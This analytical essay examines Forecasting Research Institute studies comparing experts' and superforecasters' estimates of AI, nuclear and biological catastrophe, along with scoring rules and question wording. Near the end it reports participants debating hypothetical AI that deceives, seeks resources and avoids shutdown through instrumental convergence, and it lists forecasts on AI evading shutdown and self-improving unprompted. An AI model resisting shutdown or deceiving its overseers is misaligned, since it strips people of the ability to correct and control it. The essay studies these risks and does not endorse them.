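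Timing could still explain part of the gap if superforecasters expect a long delay after AGI. The 2026 definition covers only non-physical work, so a forecaster could accept the 2047 date and still think, as James and others did in 2023, that robots, factories and widespread use would take another century. A deadline of, say, fifty years after AGI would remove the disagreement about when AGI arrives but not about this delay. To separate the delay from the size of the risk, FRI would have to ask about several such deadlines and see whether the ratio between the groups' estimates keeps falling, as it does for Ana and Ben, or levels off, as it does for Ana and Carl.

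## Lower death tolls and nearer dates in later studies

Most of the XPT's forecasters will be dead before anyone can check their answers for 2100. Since the XPT, FRI has also asked about disasters that are smaller or could happen sooner, with death tolls as low as fifty. It has asked about nuclear war too, which helps test whether experts give higher estimates than superforecasters on other risks or only on AI.

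### Ten million deaths from nuclear weapons

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. That death toll is one-eightieth of the XPT's threshold for catastrophe. They still wanted a high threshold, because few other weapons can kill on such a scale within minutes, and because people seemed to discuss preventing the worst cases less than preventing any use of nuclear weapons.

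The study had 110 nuclear experts, compared with the XPT's 12. All had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The experts' median estimate was 5%, while the median was 1% for 41 superforecasters and 10% for 401 members of the public. So experts can give much higher estimates than superforecasters on dangers other than AI. But the groups overlapped, since at least a quarter of the experts answered 1% or less.

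In the XPT, the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' medians was smaller for nuclear catastrophe than for AI catastrophe, and it barely changed with the deadline. The nuclear experts' medians were 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' 0.5%, 1.8% and 4%. For AI catastrophe, the ratio fell from 35 for 2030 to 5.6 for 2100. One likely reason for the difference is that nuclear weapons already exist, so forecasters have no arrival date to disagree about.

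The superforecasters' estimates in the two studies are inconsistent. In the XPT in 2022, they gave a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity a 0.5% chance by 2030 and 1.8% by 2050, which suggests about 1.5% by 2045. In 2024, they gave a war that kills 10 million people only a 1% chance by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second figure should be higher. But different superforecasters took part, and the XPT began only four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The change of people or date must have lowered the estimate more than the eightyfold cut in the death toll raised it.

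Participants in the 2024 study also forecast events that might lead to a nuclear catastrophe. The table gives some of the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| A country launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
| A country deliberately attacks with nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
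| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills more than 500 people in a year | 5% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |

The groups' estimates were close for the more likely events and differed by the largest ratios for very unlikely ones. The experts' estimates were not always higher, even for unlikely events. For example, they gave a 1% chance that a state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters gave 5%.

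If fighting broke out between Russia and the United States, both groups would roughly triple their estimates of a nuclear catastrophe, to about 15% for the experts and about 3% for the superforecasters. The gap would still be about fivefold. Similarly, assuming that powerful AI arrives hardly changed the gap in the 2023 study.

### Epidemics with AI's help

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). Both groups also gave estimates for thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had gained a particular capability.

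The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments. If these rates applied every year for a decade, the risk over the decade would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median forecast was 1.25%. That forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

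The epidemic counts whether or not AI plays any part in it. AI's effect is measured by the difference between the forecasts, so nobody has to classify disasters that AI only makes more likely, such as an attack by terrorists who might have failed without a chatbot. But the difference of 1.2 percentage points may not all come from the capability. If an LLM matched virologists in early 2026, as the scenario assumed, it could have much more capable successors by 2028, and some forecasters may have had those in mind.

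Most participants expected LLMs to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. Models had probably also achieved another of the capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. By the experts' reasoning, the risk for 2028 was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, unless the models' early success on the test made the experts doubt that it measured real danger.

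FRI describes the generalists' forecasts as similar to the experts'. This fits the earlier estimates of biological risk, where the two groups differed by a factor of about 140 for extinction, by Clancy's calculation, but only 2.6 for the death of 1% of humanity. However, the epidemic study also had a nearer date and different experts, so the lower death toll may not be the only reason for the similarity.

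New evidence later brought the forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial, run by Active Site, of whether LLMs improve people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. The range of their estimates narrowed noticeably once they had also seen one another's forecasts. In the XPT, by contrast, four months of debate had little effect, perhaps because no experiment could test what the two sides disagreed about.

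### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covered deaths caused by AI in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

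Here the superforecasters' estimate was higher than the experts'. The low threshold did not guarantee that the two groups would agree, since the superforecasters could have answered 35%, as the public did. They apparently assume that AI will cause serious accidents or attacks.

Forecasters can still give extinction a low probability, because the crash of one large airliner can kill far more than 50 people, and a cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. They most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next from military systems. None of these causes requires an AI that wants to harm people, which the concerned group feared most in 2023.

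Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. Combined with their medians for 2050, this puts the chance by 2035 at about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The question could therefore resolve soon, unlike the XPT's questions about catastrophe. But the groups' forecasts are so close that the result will provide little evidence about which group understands AI risk better.

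Another question used the XPT's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Participants answered it for different scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
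|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question, so it is unclear whether the gap between experts and superforecasters at this threshold has changed since 2022. The panel's experts seem less worried than the XPT's AI experts. The panel's median was 10% even assuming rapid progress, while the XPT's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming any scenario. An expert who agreed with the panel's median for each scenario and thought the two scenarios equally likely would answer 6%.

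The weight to give each scenario is uncertain. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread an earlier question about AI progress scenarios because it was long and complicated. FRI changed the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

Participants in the survey also seem to have disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. They estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, and FRI calculated how much of that risk each person attributed to AI. The median expert attributed about 67% to AI with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and thought the dangers that didn't involve AI were substantial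 by themselves.

Part of that dispute is about attribution. FRI's summary describes the event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. A forecaster going only by "AI-related" would probably count more wars and pandemics.

### Which earlier events would change minds about extinction

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues kept extinction by 2100 as the final outcome and looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of it. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. By default, each person described increasingly strong signs of danger in 2030, 2050 and 2070, choosing events that seemed at least 10% likely. Some picked other years because they expected AI to advance faster.

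FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much a person should expect to learn from its answer.

A very alarming event can still score low if it is very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. One event, with a one in 10,000 chance of happening, would raise that estimate to 20%, and another, with a 20% chance, would raise it to 3%. The second is the better one to ask about, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing from the first.

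The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and be met with an ineffectual response. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, on average. The figure was only 0.28% for the best of the ten popular questions from forecasting platforms that FRI tested, and 0.14% for one about when machines would match human intelligence. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

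Another high-scoring question, at 3.6%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights or property by 2030. It would resolve yes if, for instance, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. FRI found precise criteria for this limited loss of control, though not for the permanent kind it left out of the 2023 study.

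Even the best question would leave almost 94% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The scores are also rough because the eight forecasters spent no more than a minute on each question. The experts tended to prefer questions about advanced capabilities and alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the superforecasters found questions about concrete harm more useful. This difference may reflect their views on risk rather than their training, since the experts were mostly very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical.

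McCaslin and colleagues took their definition of extinction from the XPT and explain its causal rule in more detail than the question's short wording. AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. The rule covered events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial involvement of AI within the previous year.

Under this rule, extinction from a virus that amateur terrorists made with AI's help would count, even though the terrorists chose to kill. It might not count if they had stored the virus for two years before releasing it. XPT forecasters who read the full rule would probably not have blamed only the terrorists, so different readings of "cause" are a weaker explanation for the gap in extinction estimates than the short wording suggests.

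### Comparing the studies

The table compares the later studies with the XPT and the 2023 study. For the 2023 study, the ratio gap is between the concerned group and the skeptics.

| Study | Threshold | Deadline | Required cause | Medians and ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI extinction | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | AI as direct or proximate cause | 3% and 0.38% (7.9) |
| XPT, AI catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI | 12% and 2.13% (5.6) |
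| XPT, nuclear catastrophe | Same as for AI catastrophe | 2100 | Nuclear weapons | 8% and 4% (2) |
| 2023 study | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | Would not have occurred without AI developed after 2022 | 20% and 0.12% (167) |
| *Conditional Trees*, 2024 | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | AI as a proximate cause | Not comparable, because FRI sought people with particular views |
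| Nuclear study, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths within five years | 2045 | Nuclear weapons | 5% and 1% (5) |
| Epidemic study, 2025 | More than 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | Humans, with or without AI | Experts 0.3%, generalists similar |
| Expert panel, 2026, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Expert panel, 2026, smaller harm | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | AI | 62% and 70% (0.9) |

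The XPT's figures for AI and nuclear catastrophe are the fairest to compare across dangers, because the same superforecasters answered both questions in the same months, with the same death toll and deadline. The nuclear experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters'. If specialists in any danger gave estimates twice as high as the superforecasters', this would account for about 40% of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the other 60% would be specific to AI.

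The same comparison gives a very different result for extinction, where the nuclear experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'. That would account for more than 90% of the gap over AI. The 2024 study's ratio of 5 would also account for more than 90% of the gap over AI catastrophe, though that study used a lower death toll and different people. The XPT had only 12 nuclear experts, so its ratio of 2 could easily have been higher or lower. These studies show that experts can be more pessimistic outside AI too, but not how much of the AI gap this explains.

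Comparing the ratios for AI across death tolls is less fair. The ratio is 7.9 for extinction and 0.9 for an event that kills 50 people, and the lower threshold probably explains much of the difference. But the panel's experts are also a broader group than the XPT's, they answered after four more years of AI progress, and the smaller event can consist entirely of economic damage. The panel could provide a better test, because its members answered questions about both the smaller harm and the XPT's definition of catastrophe in the same survey. Comparing the superforecaster and expert medians for both questions would show how the gap between the groups changes with the death toll.

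## Asking and rewarding when the outcome cannot be checked

Precise resolution criteria improve forecasts partly because someone will eventually apply them. A forecaster who misreads a question about next year's inflation loses points when the figure comes out, and will probably read the next question more carefully. The XPT's criteria for extinction by 2100 are also precise, but anyone who misread them in 2022 will not see a result in time to learn from it. One skeptic in the 2023 study misread the million-year rule, and scoring could not reveal the mistake.

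### Why a score barely separates 0.38% from 3%

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score if they report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) defines it as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores range from 0, the best, to 2. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't.

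If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster answers q, the expected score is:

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first part depends only on the event. The second part is the penalty for a wrong answer, which grows with the square of the error in percentage points. It is zero when q equals p, so forecasters do best by answering honestly. The table applies the formula to the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100.

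| Answer | Score if there is no extinction | Score if there is | Expected score if the true risk is 0.38% | Expected score if the true risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.00003 | 1.985 | 0.0076 | 0.0596 |
| 3% | 0.0018 | 1.882 | 0.0089 | 0.0582 |

Whichever answer is right, giving the other worsens the expected score by only 0.0014. If the true probability of an event is 60%, answering 40% worsens the expected score by 0.08, almost sixty times as much. A forecaster who makes that mistake on a hundred short-range questions will see the effect on their total score, whereas extinction by 2100 can happen at most once.

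Suppose a tournament paid $1,000 for a perfect score, nothing for the worst score, and proportional amounts in between. A forecaster who believed the probability was 3% but answered 0.38% would expect to lose 69 cents compared with answering 3%. Even that small penalty exists only if forecasters can collect the prize after an extinction. If they can be paid only when humanity survives, a forecaster who answers 3% earns $999.10 and one who answers zero earns the full $1,000. Zero is then the most profitable answer whatever the forecaster believes, so the scoring rule is no longer proper.

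Few people would change a forecast to gain 90 cents that they can't collect until 2100. Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, and adds that survival to 2100 would be weak evidence of which group was right. If someone had thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally likely to be right, seeing humanity survive should raise the chance they give the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%.

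The same weakness lets people exaggerate. A forecaster who believed the risk was 1% but answered 3% to draw attention to it would expect to lose 40 cents. Karger and colleagues (2022) report that some scholars want scoring rules to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues reject this because policymakers can take the stakes into account after they receive an unbiased forecast, and because researchers known for inflated numbers would lose their credibility.

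They recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic rule, under which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If extinction occurred, forecasts of 0.001% and 0.0001% would both get Brier scores of almost exactly 2, but logarithmic scores of −11.5 and −13.8. A forecast of zero would score minus infinity, which no other forecasts could offset. The rule gives forecasters a reason to distinguish between very small probabilities, but it cannot be applied until the outcome is known, and after extinction no one would be left to reward.

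### Rigorous questions and relevant ones

In a paper written in March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve soon may provide little information about the long-run risk. One of their examples is whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, which has an indisputable answer but no bearing on AI.

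They proposed asking both short-range and long-range questions. The short-range questions would serve as early warnings, ideally each with a strong link to the long-run danger and little overlap with the others. Every long-range question would have a "shadow", a second question about what other forecasters would answer, which the organisers could score within days. Karger and colleagues call scores based on real outcomes a gold standard and scores based on other people's answers a silver one.

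They predicted that silver-standard forecasts would lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthened, because forecasters who expect to be scored soon take more care. But they acknowledged that nobody knew how fast accuracy would fade or how well the early warnings would track the long-run danger. The XPT's short-range questions can eventually be used to test the warnings against results for 2030 and perhaps 2050, but not for 2100 in time to be useful.

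### How reciprocal scoring works

The shadow questions are based on reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer. The organiser pays forecasters according to how close they came, for instance with a prize that shrinks as the squared distance from the median grows.

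The XPT differed from this design. Its participants had sharply different backgrounds, and they gave their own forecasts and predicted other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, bonuses went to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts accurately. Alexander notes that other prizes rewarded correct forecasts of smaller events that might precede a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

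On the 2100 questions, the tournament rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers, not for being right about AI. The 0.38% and 3% are medians of participants' own stated beliefs. An expert could put extinction at 3%, predict that superforecasters would say 0.4%, and earn a bonus for the second number without any check on the first.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues wanted to show that asking people to predict others' answers can still lead them to look for the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

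The 2021 paper illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if they all give the same answer. They could settle on any of the three numbers, even zero, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, their best choice is to do it too.

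This result also depends on people who put in the effort arriving at the same number. Forecasters in the XPT did not, even after four months of discussion, so an expert trying to predict the superforecasters' estimates would have done better to study their opinions than to study AI.

The paper's formal model depends on a related assumption. A forecaster in the model cares about being right and about the prize, so the best single answer is a weighted average:

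answer = w × (own estimate of the truth) + (1 − w) × (expected answer of the others)

Here w is the weight the forecaster puts on being right. In the model, each person's evidence may be off in either direction but is correct on average. The forecaster therefore has no reason to expect the others' answers to differ from her own estimate, so the two parts of the formula are equal. But if an expert believes 3% and expects the others to say 0.4%, then with a w of one half her best answer is 1.7%, which is neither her belief nor her prediction. FRI avoided this blend by asking for the belief and the prediction separately, but it gave no reward for the stated belief.

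### Does it reward knowledge of opinion?

Karger and colleagues list several ways reciprocal scoring can go wrong. Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. They may be lazy, or share answers with a friend in the other group. They may also ignore good evidence because the other group is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information to address this last problem. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

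Large teams help less when the evidence requires expertise to understand. The XPT had 32 AI experts spread over many teams. An expert who thought a technical result made AI much more dangerous could reasonably doubt that the superforecasters would read it the same way. The better the expert understood the superforecasters' doubts, the lower the expert would predict their forecasts to be, and the less that prediction would reflect the result.

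The main evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group $100 for each of the five best Brier scores. They offered a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the answers of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and entered a third group in a lottery that did not depend on accuracy. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

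| Reward | Number of people | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Predicting superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two accuracy rewards did about equally well (p = 0.40) on the first measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main one. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03) on the second, which also counted forecasts of unusually high and low values. Both accuracy rewards did better than the lottery on both measures. People in the two accuracy groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

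The experiment shows that people can forecast well when their reward depends on others' answers. But all the quantities had a public history, and the outcomes were less than a month away. The superforecasters were a sensible target because they had proven records on such questions, whereas nobody has a record on extinction. The difference on the second measure is also a small reason for caution about the XPT, whose questions are about extremes.

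In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 COVID-19 policies would affect American deaths. The teams converged, and the paper argues that their recommendations look sound in hindsight. However, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that teams may converge on a wrong answer because they share a misconception. If the XPT's two groups had converged on 1%, their agreement would not have shown that 1% was right.

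### Who predicted the others well

FRI found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. The five experts in the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

The pattern could mean that these people were better forecasters, so their lower numbers deserve more trust, but it could also arise without any difference in skill. Suppose that everyone assumes others think as they do, and that the group's median is 1%. Someone who believes 0.01% misses the median by about one percentage point, and someone who believes 20% misses it by 19 points. Scoring the error in percentage points therefore makes people with low forecasts look like better judges of opinion. If the organisers scored ratios instead, the first person would be off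 by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 20, and the ranking would reverse.

In their peer-reviewed account of the tournament (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for part of the disagreement. They found that participants who were strongly worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

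The paper argues that this would be puzzling if forecasters weighed clues about the future as ideal reasoners would. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when an embarrassing result is unlikely. A forecaster who predicts extinction by 2100 won't soon look foolish, as one who predicts a dramatic advance by 2024 might.

The finding fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after it has become much more capable. Someone with that belief would give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain this way. They suggest that worried participants thought their view was more common than it was, though a person can misjudge colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI. Low forecasts also received no feedback, so a superforecaster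 who answered 0.01% because AI had disappointed people before faced no test either. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical answers to the question about extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control, even though it had the same deadline, the same threshold for extinction and the same lack of a usable outcome as the AI question. So the lack of feedback can't by itself have caused their disagreement about AI. More likely, they disagreed for other reasons and the lack of feedback let the disagreement last.

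Forecasters could have kept reading the question differently for the same reason. The short-range questions had clearer outcomes and resolved sooner, so forecasters could have agreed on them because there was less ambiguity, because they might be proved wrong, or because they had similar expectations. All of these varied together in the tournament. FRI could separate them by asking a vague question with a near date and a precise question with a distant one.

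Participants also may not have put in the effort that reciprocal scoring assumes. In the comments on FRI's announcement, one reader cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject, which could have raised or lowered their median. A participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, waiting more than a week for feedback, and finding that many colleagues had written their notes hastily.

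The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes reviews of research, commissioned outside reviews of the tournament report. It released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 and a second evaluation three days later. In a comment under FRI's announcement, it later shared a comparison, made with the AI model Claude, of the original report and the journal version. According to this comparison, some revisions may have responded to the reviewers, but the journal version left out several major suggestions, including further statistical inference. The Unjournal invited corrections, since the model or the reviewers could be wrong.

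Statistical inference would show how much the medians might have changed with a different sample of participants. Another commenter noted that, for extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters, and five times for general experts on existential risk. Such intervals can be narrow even if every forecaster is very unsure, because they describe only the group's median. They also leave out anything that shifts all the answers together, such as the answer format.

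### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the answer format by asking some members of the public for the probability of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in X". A reader of the tournament report pointed out in a comment on the institute's announcement that the odds format lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. A change of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

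The reader blamed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages usually describe things like elections, so people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds. Another commenter suspected that examples of very rare events had more influence than the format did. To test this, they proposed pairing percentages mostly with very rare events, such as death by lightning, and odds with more common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

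An FRI employee replied in a personal capacity that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts had already formed careful views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the first reader answered that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter. He imagined that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Applied to the medians for 2100, this would give 0.00038% for the superforecasters and 0.0003% for the experts, making the superforecasters the more worried group.

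No one has shown that anything like this would happen, and an expert who has argued in print for a 10% risk is unlikely to switch to one in 100,000 because of the answer box. The answer box could much more easily affect the superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. That figure is about a third of the lifetime chance of dying from lightning in the commenter's example, and a forecaster who thinks extinction by 2030 is practically impossible can express this only by choosing how many zeros to write.

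Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite research showing that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. They recommend that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the true answer is known. If forecasters haven't had such practice, an estimate of 0.0001% is best read as "extremely unlikely", and the 200-fold gap for 2030 could have been several times larger or smaller if the question had been asked in another format. The medians for catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% and 12%, fall in a range that people use more often, so the 5.6-fold gap between them probably depends less on how FRI asked the question.

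## Whether the two groups expect different things from AI

People who agree on what a question means may still expect different futures. The 2023 study provides the most direct evidence on this, because FRI had the skeptics and the concerned group explain their forecasts to each other and name events that would change their minds.

### Eighty hours of argument

At the end of the study, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups summed up the skeptics' case as saying that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both also recognized the concerned group's arguments that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and that competition makes developers careless. The skeptics credited the concerned group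 with one argument it rarely made itself, that such a large danger calls for caution even if it is unlikely.

FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays on AI, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The skeptics worked for a median of 80 hours, but their forecasts barely changed.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They acknowledge that someone can summarize an argument without fully absorbing it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

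### Would an AI have a reason to kill people?

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about what goals it would have. Gus, a skeptic, thought a sentient AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes without trying to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics thought violence and deception would put an AI at too great a disadvantage. Dean argued that a deceptive system would waste resources on deception, perform worse than an honest one, and get caught.

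The concerned participants replied that an AI needn't hate people to harm them. They relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Vincent imagined an AI whose only aim is to add money to a bank account. It might keep people around while they are useful and later stop providing for them. Stella thought that even an AI with a limited goal could behave this way, and that someone would eventually build one with an unlimited goal. An AI that is safe only because people have restricted its abilities might then be unable to stop the AI with the unlimited goal.

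The groups also disagreed about whether training on human data would give AI human values. One skeptic expected that it would. Stella answered that people can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal, so an AI could imitate people without sharing their values and then act differently in an unfamiliar situation.

The concerned group has the stronger argument about indifference. The number of possible goals matters little if most of them require the same resources, and humans have driven many large mammals to extinction unintentionally. But the skeptics were right that instrumental convergence was mostly a theoretical argument in 2023, one that explained how an AI could become dangerous without establishing how often that would happen.

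### Would people stop it in time?

The skeptics expected people to notice trouble and respond. Hank thought that humans would shut AI down if it caused growing harm, and James thought the other side underestimated very good but imperfect safeguards. Among the concerned participants, Zoe argued that countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety if they expected the best AI models to bring a strategic advantage. Teshi complained that AI companies were not taking even straightforward precautions.

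Neither group consistently expected more AI regulation than the other. The skeptics gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80%. On another question about AI regulation, the skeptics' median was higher, at 50% compared with the concerned group's 36%. The median participant in each group said that a testing rule would not change their estimate of existential risk. The skeptics' confidence therefore seems to have depended less on particular laws than on how well they expected people to respond once AI caused trouble.

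### Which outcome needs the longer chain of events?

Many skeptics thought extinction would require a long series of steps. Someone must build a superintelligent AI, it must have harmful goals, people must fail to control it, and it must then manage to kill everyone. If there are five such steps and each has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

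Teshi noted that the concerned group tended to reason the other way round, treating survival as the outcome that requires a series of steps to succeed. Developers must solve the technical problem, companies must use the solution, governments must restrain those who don't, and so on. If there are five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance of extinction is about 67%.

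Both calculations are valid, but they can't both be accurate. The first leaves out other routes to extinction, and the second leaves out other routes to survival, such as AI progress stalling. Each can also go wrong if forecasters treat the steps as unrelated. An AI that has escaped human control is probably very capable, so it should be more likely than a typical AI to be able to kill everyone. The chains help identify which step people disagree about, but the answer can depend mostly on the starting point.

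### What each group expected to happen first

FRI also asked about events that could happen much sooner. The table gives some of the medians.

| Event by 2030, unless another date is given | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| An AI system can assemble a complicated model car | 20% | 5% |
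| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% |
| An AI, unprompted, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% |

The forecasts of economic growth are strong evidence of a substantive disagreement. Economists measure world output every year, so the question leaves less room for interpretation than one about existential catastrophe. Yet the lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%.

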